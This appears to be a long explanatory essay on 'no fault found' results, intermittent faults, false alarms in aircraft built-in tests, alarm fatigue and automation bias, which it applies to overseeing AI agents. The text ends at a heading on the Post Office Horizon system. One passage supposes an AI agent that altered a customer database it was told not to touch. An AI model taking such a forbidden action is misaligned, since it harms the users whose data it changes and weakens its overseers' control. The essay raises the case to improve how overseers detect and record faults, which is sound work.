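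The NFF rate alone cannot show whether the reported faults existed. In one study, 96 per cent of the car cruise-control modules that customers had returned passed the manufacturer's bench test. The researchers concluded that the test was inappropriate because it did not reproduce conditions in a car. Ungar replies that many of the modules may never have been faulty. Either explanation could produce the 96 per cent, and choosing between them requires knowing how the modules behaved before and after the test.

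### Radar faults that stayed in the aircraft

The research institute RAND collected that kind of information on the radars of American F-15 and F-16 fighters, mostly in 1984 and 1985. *Maturing Weapon Systems for Improved Availability at Lower Costs* (Dumond, Eden and colleagues, 1994) brings the results together.

Faults can be divided into two types. A Type A fault is definite and repeatable, so its symptoms appear whenever the equipment runs, in use or on test. Most mechanical faults are like this. A Type B fault is intermittent and depends on the mission or the surroundings, so the equipment may work normally much of the time. Maintenance procedures grew out of experience with Type A faults and assume that tests are complete and accurate, so a unit that passes is treated as having no fault.

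Technicians working at the aircraft repaired close to 80 per cent of the faults that F-16 pilots reported in the lighting and landing gear, but only about half of those in the fire control system, which includes the radar.

On one F-16, the researchers followed the radar's low-power radio frequency unit through 117 flights over about six months. The built-in test indicated a fault on 41 flights, in no regular pattern, and the pilot reported only two of these faults to maintenance. The first report came in July, when smoke from a circuit board in the unit entered the cockpit. Nobody had acted on the 12 indications before it. Technicians replaced the unit, but the built-in test gave 29 more indications before the pilot reported another, towards the end of the year.

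Some flights without an indication still had problems. The pilot noted 14 problems, such as false targets and trouble locking on, and the built-in test missed eight of them. After 11 of the 14, the pilot still rated the aircraft fully capable of its missions.

In October the pilot asked for maintenance because of false targets on a flight when the radar's built-in test had indicated no fault. Technicians ran the test on the ground, found nothing and took no further action. They did the same when the pilot complained again after more flights. They had no record of the earlier fault indications, and Dumond and colleagues suspect that they would have removed the unit if they had seen one. This radar's built-in test seldom gave false alarms, so the indications deserved to be taken seriously. The unit stayed in the aircraft until January, when the contractor asked to test it.

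This was an extreme case, but across the F-16 study pilots reported only about one in five of the faults that they or the built-in test had noticed. Technicians at the aircraft then repaired 51 per cent of the reported radar faults. The intermediate workshop fixed 68 per cent of the radar units it received, and the depot repaired 80 per cent of the circuit boards it received. Dumond and colleagues multiplied the three repair rates together, and then multiplied the result by the share reported:

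- Share of reported faults repaired: 0.51 × 0.68 × 0.80 = 0.28
- Share of all faults removed: 0.20 × 0.28 = 0.056

That is about 1 in 18, which they round to 1 in 20.

The result is rougher than it looks. The 20 per cent seems to be a proportion of fault indications, so if the built-in test signalled the same fault on ten flights and the pilot reported it once, that would count as one in ten even though maintenance had heard about the fault. The 28 per cent is calculated as if every repair had to succeed at all three levels, but an aircraft has a working radar again as soon as technicians replace the right unit, whether or not the workshop can mend the old one. The calculation makes more sense as a rough estimate of how often a fault is removed from the whole fleet, because a unit that the workshop fails to mend goes back into stock and then into another aircraft.

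The F-15 data support the same conclusion. Of the radar faults that people identified, 85 per cent had been identified before. For 20 per cent of the units it received, the workshop made a repair unrelated to the fault in flight. A record of "fault found and repaired" is therefore weaker confirmation of the original report than it sounds, because the technicians may have found a different fault.

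Crews also seem to have tolerated many real faults in peacetime. Preliminary data from the 1991 Gulf War suggested that repair requests for advanced components were more than twice the peacetime rate. Dumond and colleagues attribute this to crews reporting more faults when their lives might depend on the equipment, though harder use probably caused some new faults.

### Rogue units

Some units accounted for a large share of the trouble. Over three months, one F-15 signal processor went to the workshop 12 times and one transmitter went 10 times. RAND calls such items lemons, and airlines call them rogue units. Lemons made up about 9 per cent of one type of radar processor but provided only 3 per cent of its flying hours.

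Dumond and colleagues compare the rogue units in the F-15 radar with the rest.

| | Rogue units | Other units |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to the workshop | 382 | 768 |
| Average time between removals | 4 hours | 34 hours |
| Visits that found no evidence of failure | 35% | 40% |
| Visits that ended in reseating or adjustment | 24% | 24% |
| Visits that ended in replacing a part | 34% | 33% |
| Circuit boards used | 181 | 362 |
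| Circuit boards used per 1,000 flying hours | 44.0 | 2.1 |

The bench test barely helped to distinguish rogue units from the others. Rogue units accounted for 33 per cent of all workshop visits and 30 per cent of the visits in which the test found no evidence of failure. The repairs were no more informative, since technicians adjusted units and replaced parts at nearly the same rates in both groups.

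Removal history separated rogue units from sound ones very well, but partly because RAND chose candidates by how often they were removed from aircraft. A sound unit could acquire a bad history by chance, or because it was repeatedly installed in an aircraft with a fault somewhere else. Martin Story of Delta called the second case being "the victim of a repetitive airplane". Better evidence that rogue units were really faulty comes from detailed engineering analyses of some of them, which found problems under heat or vibration that did not show up in ordinary bench tests.

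It is less clear how much worse they were. Both groups used about 0.47 circuit boards per visit, so units that were removed 8.5 times as often should have used 8.5 times as many boards per flying hour, but the last row of the table gives 21 times as many. This may be because the 34-hour average leaves out good units that stayed in their aircraft throughout the study, and so understates the difference.

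A later study of a different radar also supports the use of individual histories. In *How to Improve Maintenance Using Serial Number Tracking Data*, Soto Arriagada and Goodwyn (2010) followed assemblies from the US Navy's APG-65 radar by serial number and measured the flying hours between repairs. Some assemblies were less reliable than others of the same design, even after the analysts allowed for factors such as age, use and earlier repairs. The analysts could identify these assemblies early in their service lives. The Navy traditionally looked at the average failure rate for the whole type, which would not have revealed them.

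### Why a quiet test bench hides faults

A unit in a fighter gets hot, shakes and works with other equipment, but on a bench it usually sits still at room temperature. Khan and colleagues explain how this difference can hide a fault. Heat makes the metals in a solder joint expand, and vibration rubs electrical contacts against each other. Either can damage a connection so that it breaks for less than a millionth of a second and then closes again. A tin coating can also grow fine metal whiskers that cause a short circuit and then melt, which removes the evidence.

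Some faults appear only under load or after long use. Others may occur only when several units interact, so a workshop that tests each unit alone cannot reproduce them. One avionics manager told Avionics Magazine that some faults in business jets appeared only after two or more hours of flying, and another complained that manufacturers did not run their tests long enough to reveal heating problems.

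Anderson explains that conventional testers can also miss a very brief break, because they measure one circuit at a time and average the reading. In a unit with 1,000 circuits, such a tester measures each one for about a thousandth of the test.

Anderson's company makes a machine that monitors every circuit at once. Anderson's advertising formula exaggerates the advantage by squaring the number of circuits, when in the worked example of nine circuits the coverage rises only ninefold, from 9 seconds to 81. The results in use are more persuasive. The US Air Force tried the machine on a later F-16 radar, whose low-power radio frequency unit had the highest NFF cost of any electronic box on the aircraft, according to Aviation Today's *Perspectives Finding No Fault* (2010). Anderson reports that 60 per cent of the radar units tested had at least one intermittent circuit that conventional equipment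 had missed.

An intermittent circuit may not have caused the original complaint, and the 60 per cent does not apply to the whole fleet, because units sent to a depot are already suspected of being faulty. But Anderson also reports that the average time between depot repairs more than tripled. That would be surprising if the circuits had been harmless, although the figure comes from the company selling the machine.

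Faults that come and go can also be serious while they last. On a BMI airliner flying from Khartoum to Beirut, an intermittent failure in the electrical generating system disturbed the rudder trim, which made the left wing dip by 10 degrees and took the aircraft 37 kilometres off course. Some of the pilots' displays flickered or went blank.

### The same problem with an AI agent

An AI agent can also have Type B faults. Suppose an agent reports that, five hours into a job, it changed a customer database that it had been told to leave alone. Its overseers give the same instruction to a fresh copy, which obeys it. This does not prove that the report was a false confession, because the new test could differ from the original job in several ways that matter.

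In the original job, the instruction may have been hundreds of pages back in the model's context (the text it was working from), whereas in the test it is a few lines away. Such a short test is like a bench test that ends before the unit has warmed up.

The state of the agent's tools can matter in the same way. A connection meant for a practice database may have switched to the real one after an error, whereas the overseers' test starts with every connection set correctly. The agent would then have made the change it reported, but the fault would lie in the connection, just as a burnt antenna joint caused the false cloud.

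Overseers can miss a real fault by chance, even if they rerun the agent under the same conditions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may fail on one run and succeed on the next. If it fails on 5 per cent of runs and each run is independent, there is a 60 per cent chance that ten reruns will all succeed (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60). The overseers would need 59 reruns to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5 per cent.

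Overseers of software have an advantage over an avionics workshop because they can save much of the situation in which the failure happened. A useful record would include the full context, the tools' outputs, the state of the files, the exact model version and its sampling settings. Luo and colleagues' replays of terminal agents show that this can work well when a job runs in a self-contained environment. It is harder when the agent was using a live website or another company's service, because nobody saved the state of that site or service at the time.

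An AI rogue unit is more likely to be a particular installation, with its own stored memory, tools and permissions, than a particular copy of the model. Copies of a model have identical weights, the numbers set in training, whereas two radar processors of the same design can age differently. To find a rogue installation, overseers would need to log disputed reports separately for each one, because an average over all users of the model would hide it, just as the Navy's averages hid bad radar assemblies.

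### "No fault found" or "fault not found"

Khan and colleagues favor the term "fault not found" because it implies there is more work to do. They also want the industry to agree on one term so that people can compare records. Their own literature search had to cover seven terms.

The construction-vehicle manufacturer that objected to renaming believes workshops accept these results because they do not understand the causes, and that a new name would not help them do so. Khan and colleagues agree that the causes need more attention but think common terms would help people study them.

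The wording used to record these cases can overstate the test result. The US Navy uses the code A-799. The test established what "799" means, that technicians could not duplicate the malfunction. The "A" means that they checked the discrepancy and that no repair was required, but an intermittent fault may need repair even if it did not appear during the test.

However, a more careful label helps only if the original report stays with the unit. Dumond and colleagues found that when maintainers could not confirm a problem, they treated the component as good, and whoever handled the component next often had no access to the record of the report. A different label would not have helped the technicians who twice found nothing wrong with the F-16's radar, because they had no list of the earlier indications.

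## How often do built-in tests raise false alarms, and how do people respond?

The built-in test in that F-16 radar seldom gave false alarms, but many others have raised far more false alarms than correct ones, and people who work with such tests tend to stop acting on the alarms. How justified this is depends partly on the false alarm rate, a term that can mean false alarms per operating hour or either of the two fractions described earlier.

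### Several rates from one set of alarms

The F-35 fighter's health-management system monitors the aircraft and issues a code when it detects a fault. DOT&E, the US Defense Department's office for operational testing, published preliminary figures for two versions of the aircraft's software, covering three months ending in February 2017.

| | Block 2B software | Block 3F software | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
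| Flight hours covered | 2,634 | 430 | |
| Flight hours between false alarms | 0.71 | 1.03 | 50 |
| False alarms per valid maintenance event | 14 | 33 | None set |
| Detection rate, for faults the system can detect | 90% | 96% | 98% |

Block 2B averaged one false alarm every 0.71 flight hours, or 1.4 per hour. If each valid maintenance event began with one correct alarm, 14 of every 15 alarms (93 per cent) were false.

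The chance of an alarm when nothing is wrong is harder to work out, because it depends on what counts as an opportunity for a false alarm. If an opportunity is a one-hour flight without a fault, and false alarms arrive at random at a steady rate of 1.41 an hour, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.41), or 76 per cent. If the system checks the aircraft every second and each check is an opportunity, the chance per check is about 1 in 2,600, or 0.04 per cent. A manufacturer could therefore quote 0.04 per cent and a mechanic 93 per cent for the same alarms.

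These measures can also rank two systems differently. Block 3F raised fewer false alarms per hour than Block 2B, but a larger share of its alarms were false (33 of 34, or 97 per cent). This is because real faults were rarer, as with coding agents on easier tasks. Block 3F had about one valid maintenance event every 34 flight hours, compared with one every 10 for Block 2B.

The Block 3F figures are less reliable because, at that rate, 430 hours would include only about 13 valid events. DOT&E also warned that false alarms may have gone unreported on test flights, where the control room could tell a pilot that a fault indication was false.

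The F-35's requirement of 50 hours between false alarms is strict. At Block 2B's rate of valid events, this would allow one false alarm for every five valid events, so about 17 per cent of alarms could be false. The aircraft did much better on false alarms about faults critical to flight safety. Block 2B had one every 878 hours, while the requirement allowed one every 450. These were three of the roughly 3,700 false alarms in the period.

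### Why maintenance records cannot settle the rate

Calculating any of these rates requires knowing which alarms were false. Simpson and Sheppard (1992) argue in *Analysis of False Alarms During System Design* that ordinary maintenance records cannot show this.

One definition of a false alarm is a fault indication that triggers a maintenance action where no fault exists. This excludes stray signals that software filters out and warnings that pilots ignore. US military standards of the 1980s counted false indications even if they triggered no maintenance action, but only those from built-in tests and similar monitoring circuits. In a survey for the US Air Force, one proposed definition covered any detection that nobody could repeat, which would make most intermittent faults false alarms.

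A "cannot duplicate" entry does not establish whether the warning was false. Simpson and Sheppard cite a study of more than 22,000 maintenance events on 38 systems that divided the "cannot duplicate" results into 12 subcategories, only five of which were false alarms. Sorting events this way requires a laboratory post-mortem of each one, which is too expensive to do routinely.

This makes a contractual limit on false alarms almost impossible to enforce. According to Simpson and Sheppard, no contractor will accept such a limit without the post-mortems, and on a new system only the manufacturer is qualified to do them. The customer would therefore depend on the manufacturer to judge the manufacturer's own alarms.

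Simpson and Sheppard recommend writing contracts around the cannot-duplicate rate instead, because maintenance staff already record it. They treat it as an upper bound on the false alarm rate, since it includes both the false alarms that reached maintenance and cannot-duplicate results with other causes. The bound can fail because it leaves out alarms that people ignored, as they acknowledge. It also omits false alarms that led to unnecessary repairs. When a technician replaces a working part and closes the job, the record shows a repair but not that the alarm was false.

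The cannot-duplicate rate is at least fairly predictable. Simpson and Sheppard helped to develop equations that estimate it from a system's complexity, expected failure rate and exposure to brief electrical disturbances. The equations came within 10 per cent of the actual values for two systems kept back to check them. Two systems are not many, but an estimate at the design stage is useful because a better test is cheapest to add then.

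### The V-22 and other aircraft

A built-in test can detect faults well and still raise many false alarms. Westervelt (2006), in *Fixing BIT on the V-22 Osprey*, reports that the aircraft's built-in test had a false alarm rate of 92 per cent in its 2000 operational evaluation, when the limit was 25 per cent. The same test exceeded its objectives for detecting faults and for tracing them to the right component.

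If 92 of every 100 alarms were false, 8 were correct. To bring the false share down to 25 per cent without losing any correct alarms, engineers would have had to cut the false alarms from 92 to fewer than 3, a reduction of about 97 per cent.

In 2000, FlightGlobal listed the high false alarm rate among the aircraft's shortcomings. By then, the US Marine Corps had obtained waivers for 22 deficiencies that it classed as unrelated to safety. After two crashes that year, a review panel told the programme to speed up its plan for reducing false alarms, starting with the aircraft's software.

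Later results were mixed. DOT&E (2005) judged the Marine Corps version operationally suitable after a retest that year, in which it needed 7.2 hours of maintenance labour per flight hour, well under the limit of 20. But when the Air Force tested its version in 2006, DOT&E found that high false alarm rates in the built-in diagnostics were still contributing to frequent flight delays and an excessive maintenance workload. Neither assessment quantified the false alarms, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 92 and 25 per cent the fixes had closed.

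Figures for other aircraft often measure something slightly different. About 40 per cent of the faults that the Apache helicopter's built-in test reported were errors. If all of those errors were false alarms, the Apache's false-alarm rate was much lower than the V-22's 92 per cent. The test in the F-15's radar identified the right unit only about a third of the time, but there may still have been a fault when it identified the wrong one.

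The F-35's figures over several years show that detection and false alarms can change in the same direction or in opposite directions. The 2013 and 2014 figures come from an earlier DOT&E report.

| | Detection rate | Flight hours between false alarms | False alarms per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 73% | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| May 2014 | 81% | 0.23 | 4.3 |
| February 2017, Block 2B | 90% | 0.71 | 1.4 |

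In 2014 the system detected more faults than in 2013 and raised two and a half times as many false alarms per hour. A more sensitive test would have that effect. By 2017 both figures were better than in 2013, so reducing false alarms did not require detecting fewer faults. The comparison is rough because the software and the mix of aircraft changed over those years.

DOT&E's later reports contain less on the subject. Its fiscal year 2024 assessment, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, gives no false alarm rate, but it lists incorrect diagnostics among the reasons some removed parts later turn out to be sound. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared 'Effective,' But Full Extent of Capabilities in Combat Less Clear* reports that a new electronic-warfare suite for the F-15 raised a significant number of false alarms in flight tests, though DOT&E considered that the problem had improved.

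### What the remedies cost

Engineers can reduce false alarms in several ways, but most of these methods can also hide real faults. NASA's *False Alarm Mitigation Techniques*, a design guide based on the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, excludes missed faults because they are not false alarms. That definition is reasonable, but designers still have to account for both kinds of error.

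**Repeat polling** means running the same check several times and raising an alarm only if enough of the results are bad. Suppose a fault-free unit gives a bad reading on 1 per cent of checks, a unit with a steady fault on 95 per cent, and a unit with an intermittent fault on 30 per cent. The table shows how often three independent checks would raise an alarm under different rules.

| Bad readings needed | Sound unit | Steady fault | Intermittent fault |
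|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 3 | 3.0% | 99.99% | 65.7% |
| At least 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 99.3% | 21.6% |
| All 3 | 0.0001% | 85.7% | 2.7% |

Requiring two bad readings instead of one removes 99 per cent of the false alarms and almost none of the alarms for steady faults. But it also removes two-thirds of the alarms for intermittent faults, the faults a workshop is least likely to find later. The benefit is smaller if the errors are not independent. For example, when heat disrupts a sensor, three checks within the same second may all be wrong.

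**Filtering over time** applies the same idea to a signal that the system monitors continuously. The system raises the alarm only if the signal stays outside its limits for a set time. A filter that waits a tenth of a second will remove most electrical noise. It will also hide a cracked joint that opens for a millionth of a second at a time, however often it opens, unless the system counts these brief interruptions separately.

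**Wider tolerances** make each reading less likely to trigger an alarm. Suppose a healthy power supply averages 5.0 volts, with normal variation of 0.1 volts (one standard deviation). An alarm set at 0.2 volts either side of the average would go off on 4.6 per cent of healthy readings. Widening the limits to 0.3 volts cuts this to 0.27 per cent. But if a fault raises the average to 5.3 volts, the wider limits catch it on 50 per cent of readings instead of 84 per cent. A larger fault would still trigger the alarm nearly every time, so wider tolerances mostly make it harder to catch faults while they are still small.

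**Voting** requires several monitors to agree. On the Space Shuttle, five general-purpose computers were connected to the same 28 data channels, and a majority had to detect a failure before the system declared one. Voting is very effective when one computer malfunctions, but it gives no protection against a bad reading that reaches all five. If only one monitor can detect a real fault, the others will outvote it.

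**Cross-checks** compare the results of different tests to see whether they confirm or contradict each other. In a chain of components with a test after each one, a failure in the first component should usually disturb the later test results too. If the first test fails and every later test passes, the first result is suspect. Simpson and Sheppard propose scoring how well a design supports such checks, based on how many pairs of tests can confirm or deny each other. A fully tested chain scores 0.5, which they treat as ideal, and they advise careful analysis of any real system that scores below 0.1. Removing redundant tests to save money lowers the score. If a later test passes only because it is insensitive to the fault, the system may dismiss a correct alarm.

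**Recording the conditions** at the moment of an alarm can help explain it without suppressing any alarms. A device that logs temperature, vibration and supply voltage can show that a warning came on only during hard turns, so the workshop knows what to reproduce. NASA recommends keeping a log and looking for the root cause of every anomaly that does not match a known failure. Westervelt (2004), in *Root cause analysis of BIT false alarms*, sets out a seven-step process for this analysis, to be completed before the aircraft reaches its users.

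If engineers cannot remove the cause of an anomaly, NASA advises them to modify the test to tolerate the anomaly. This is sensible when the anomaly is harmless but dangerous when it comes from a real fault. A warning that appears only under vibration may be harmless noise, but it is also typical of a loose connection. If an engineer mistakes a loose connection for noise, the modified test will ignore the fault.

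Of these methods, cross-checks and better sensors are the most likely to reduce false alarms without missing real faults, because they add information. Repeat polling, filtering and wider tolerances mainly change how much evidence the system requires to report a fault. They suit tests where false alarms are brief and real faults last, but are a poor choice where intermittent faults are common.

The F-35 programme developed a filter that combines several of these ideas. It targets ordinary false alarms, duplicate codes from a single failure, and nuisance codes that appear only on aircraft with unusual configurations, such as test aircraft. DOT&E expected the filter to help, but not enough to meet the requirement. Meeting it would mean raising the time between false alarms from 0.71 to 50 hours, which requires eliminating more than 98 per cent of them.

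### Ignored alarms

False alarms waste maintenance time. According to Simpson and Sheppard, they also lead people to start ignoring warnings they think are false, and some of those warnings are real. Simpson and Sheppard count the failures behind these ignored warnings as undetected, even though the built-in test did detect them.

People tend to respond less often to alarms that are frequently false, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were real. About 90 per cent of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were real. Most of the others responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

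Responding to alarms only as often as they prove real works badly when people can't tell real alarms from false ones. If 25 per cent of alarms are real and a person responds to 25 per cent of them, they will act on only a quarter of the real ones. Even if the test detects 90 per cent of faults, fewer than a quarter of all faults will then get any attention. It makes more sense to check every alarm if checking takes little effort compared with the expected damage from ignoring it, and to check none if it does not.

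The effect is weaker when people have other evidence. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed 495 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close together. Overall, 45 per cent were false, ranging from 28 to 58 per cent across control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but they showed no sign of ignoring true ones or responding more slowly. They could watch the traffic for themselves and had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

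This suggests that a high false alarm rate does the most harm when the alarm is the only evidence. A controller can look at the radar screen, but a pilot who sees a fault code for a processor inside a sealed box usually has nothing to check it against.

Maintenance crews on the F-35 responded to poor diagnostics by doing more checks of their own. DOT&E reported in 2014 that crews ran extra built-in tests by hand, scheduled additional inspections and relied on the contractor's specialists. This helped them find faults, but it increased maintenance hours per flight hour and reduced the number of flights. Crews also had to deal with contradictory records in the aircraft's logistics system. One application used fault codes to list aircraft as unfit for any mission, while another listed the same aircraft as fit. Testers first noted this in December 2012, and it was still a problem in 2017.

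### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

The cry-wolf effect concerns what people do when an alarm sounds, but they also have to decide how closely to watch a system when none is sounding. Joachim Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings*, uses "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for trusting that all is well when there is no alarm.

An overseer's compliance (acting on alarms) should depend on how often alarms are correct, and their reliance (trusting passes) on how often passes are correct. An overseer could therefore reasonably show high compliance and low reliance, or the reverse. The V-22's built-in test in 2000 detected faults well, so its silence was fairly good evidence that there was no fault, but its alarms were nearly always false. The AI agents in Luo and colleagues' tests showed the opposite pattern, with about 93 per cent of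 their error signals correct but only about half of their passes.

People's compliance with an alarm and their reliance on it are not fully independent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to carry out a tracking task while using an automated alarm to monitor a system. Some students' alarms tended to miss faults, and others' tended to go off when there was no fault. Misses appeared to reduce only reliance, while false alarms reduced both and did more damage to overall performance.

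If a built-in test raises many false alarms, people may also trust it less when it raises no alarm, even when the absence of an alarm is informative. One likely reason is that people easily notice false alarms but may never learn about a missed fault. Users can therefore be too suspicious of a system that often raises alarms and too comfortable with one that rarely does.

The F-35 also provides an example of misplaced reliance on automated records. Pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight when the software becomes unstable. DOT&E's assessment for 2024 found that the logistics system could not record these resets automatically. Pilots could enter them by hand but rarely did, partly because the process was cumbersome and partly because official policy was to rely on the automated record. A lack of entries therefore did not mean that the software was stable.

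### Too much trust in advice

A system that recommends an action can cause both kinds of error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task with instruments that were always correct. Some students also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

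These students often did not use the better evidence in front of them. Professionals are also vulnerable. *Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), a systematic review, pooled results from studies of clinical decision support and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the model's ordinary recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average diagnostic score was 84.9 per cent with the ordinary recommendations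 and 73.3 per cent with the altered ones.

The doctors could choose whether to consult the recommendations, so the effect did not depend on forcing them to. The experiment is small, and its error rate of one case in two is higher than a doctor would normally encounter. That could make the result look worse than ordinary practice, because there were more errors to follow, or better, because frequent errors give people more reason to become suspicious.

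Unlike a warning light, language models also give reasons. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how explanations affected 308 people using a model's answers to factual questions. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An overseer who asks a model to explain a disputed report may therefore trust the report more without judging it any better, unless the explanation includes something to check.

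People's own accounts also suggest that confidence in AI reduces checking. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The survey cannot show whether the confidence or the reduced checking came first, and people who checked less may have had easier tasks.

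None of these experiments covers a long dispute in which an AI system keeps reporting a fault that its overseer cannot find. But they suggest that overseers are unlikely to give reports the right weight by judgement alone. The same person may dismiss a noisy alarm and accept a fluent recommendation, even if the alarm is more often right.

### What carries over to language models

Some lessons from built-in tests apply whether a circuit or a language model raises the alarm. The share of alarms that are false rises as real faults become rarer. Overseers have to investigate individual alarms to learn which were false, and they will get the false alarm rate wrong if people have stopped recording the alarms they ignore.

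The F-35's duplicate and nuisance codes have close equivalents in software work. A model reviewing a program may report one suspected mistake as five separate problems, which makes its alarm precision look better if the mistake is real and worse if it isn't. It may also report that a file is missing or a connection is blocked when this is true only in the test environment. Overseers should count such reports by cause and note the environment each one came from.

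The numbers apply much less well to language models. A built-in test usually follows a fixed procedure, so engineers can look up the voltage limit that triggered an alarm, change it and calculate the effect on false alarms and missed faults. A language model has no comparable setting for when to report a fault. Its developers can change its instructions or retrain it, but either may also change how it reports other matters. In the experiments with injected concepts, rewording the instructions alone gave one model a very high false alarm rate.

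Built-in tests also have roughly known coverage. The F-35's engineers could list the aircraft's mission-critical failures and estimate that the health-management system could detect 90 per cent of them with one version of the software and 96 per cent with the other. Researchers have no complete list of the ways a language model can go wrong, so they can't calculate such a percentage for it. They can measure a detection rate for errors they have planted or already know about, but the rate for other errors could be very different.

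Built-in tests also have the advantage of stable behaviour. The V-22 programme had years to collect alarms, find their causes and correct the software. A company that uses a language model may get a new version every few months. If overseers investigate 100 alarms and find that half are correct, the true alarm precision could plausibly be from about 40 to 60 per cent. They may have to start again with the next version before they can narrow that range.

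Repeat polling is less useful with a model, for much the same reason it fails with an overheated sensor. Asking a model the same question ten times will average out some of the randomness in its answers. But if the model has misunderstood the task, it will probably give the same wrong report most of the time, and the agreement will look like confirmation.

A model trained on its overseers' verdicts may also change what it reports, whereas a circuit's output does not depend on whether technicians believe it. The false alarm rates engineers have measured for built-in tests are therefore a poor guide to how often a model's alarms will be false. The engineers' methods are more useful, especially keeping a record of every alarm and investigating a sample of those that people dismissed.

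## What happens when a machine reports no error and people have seen one?

Missed faults can do more harm than false alarms, because a report of "no error" gives people a reason to stop looking, even when somebody has seen or felt the error. Investigators eventually established who was right in three disputes of this kind, which involved a radiotherapy machine, an airliner and an accounting system.

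### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of the machines, which gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner pieced together the fullest account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from public documents.

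In March 1986 a man in Tyler, Texas, lay down for his ninth radiation treatment. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that the patient was due for electrons, moved the cursor back up the screen, changed the letter to "e" and started the beam. The patient felt something like an electric shock in his back. As he was trying to get up, he felt a second one in his arm, and he went to the door and pounded on it.

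The operator's console, however, showed that the machine had stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and had delivered 6 units of radiation out of 202 requested. Stops like this were routine, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 underdose faults on some days. So the operator pressed the key to continue, which delivered the second dose. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

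Engineers from the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), spent a day running the machine and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. They said the machine could not have overdosed the patient and that AECL knew of no other overdoses, although the company had investigated an accident in Ontario the previous summer. They suggested an electrical fault because the patient had described a shock. An outside firm checked for one and found none, and the hospital put the machine back into use on 7 April.

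Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who felt fire on the side of his face. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service at once, but both patients died. The operator remembered what she had typed, and she and Hager repeated it until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will, which required making the correction quickly. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until Hager told them about the speed. They then measured a dose of about 25,000 rads, compared with around 200 for a normal single dose.

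The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could fail to detect a correction that the operator finished within that time. When this happened, the machine moved its turntable into position for electrons but kept the much stronger beam meant for X-rays. That beam overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading and the machine displayed an underdose when it had delivered an overdose.

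AECL had also failed to reproduce the Ontario accident. It guessed that a switch had caused it, modified the machine and announced that the change had made it at least 100,000 times safer. In January 1987, after AECL had started correcting the editing error, a patient in Yakima, Washington, received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads while the console showed only a few rads. A different software error had made the machine skip a position check on one pass in every 256.

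### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped. People who were not strapped in hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found in its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), that at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured.

The aircraft had three units that measured its speed, altitude and attitude. Two minutes before the first dive, one of them began sending brief false values, including some for the angle at which the wings met the air, and marked them as valid. The pilots meanwhile received a stream of other warnings, which were mostly spurious according to *Qantas Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA flight QF72*. The aircraft was therefore reporting many faults it did not have while accepting the bad data that made it dive.

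When the flight computers received a false value, they normally ignored it and used the last good one for 1.2 seconds. This method failed if a second false value arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ran out. According to the passages quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, QF72 was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours in which that limitation had caused a dive.

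The pilots could not determine in the air what was wrong, and they diverted to the nearest suitable airport. Investigators later tested the unit at length and found no fault. In a workshop, that result might have closed the matter. Much the same had happened two years earlier, in September 2006, when the same unit misbehaved on the same aircraft and was put back into service.

In 2008 the investigators had the flight recorder, a separate device that had stored the false values as they arrived. The recording showed that some of them were altitudes. The unit had measured the altitude correctly but labelled it as the angle of the wings, so an altitude of 37,000 feet reached the flight computers as an angle of about 50 degrees. The unit's built-in test did not detect the mislabelling.

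A third case followed in December 2008, when a different unit of the same model failed in the same way on another Qantas A330. By then the pilots had a new procedure for switching the unit off, and the aircraft did not dive. The ATSB knew of only these three cases in 128 million hours of operation. One unit accounted for two of them, so it looks very much like a rogue unit. The investigators never found what triggered the failures, but they attributed the earlier dive to that unit despite its clean tests, because the recording was better evidence.

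### The Post Office's Horizon system

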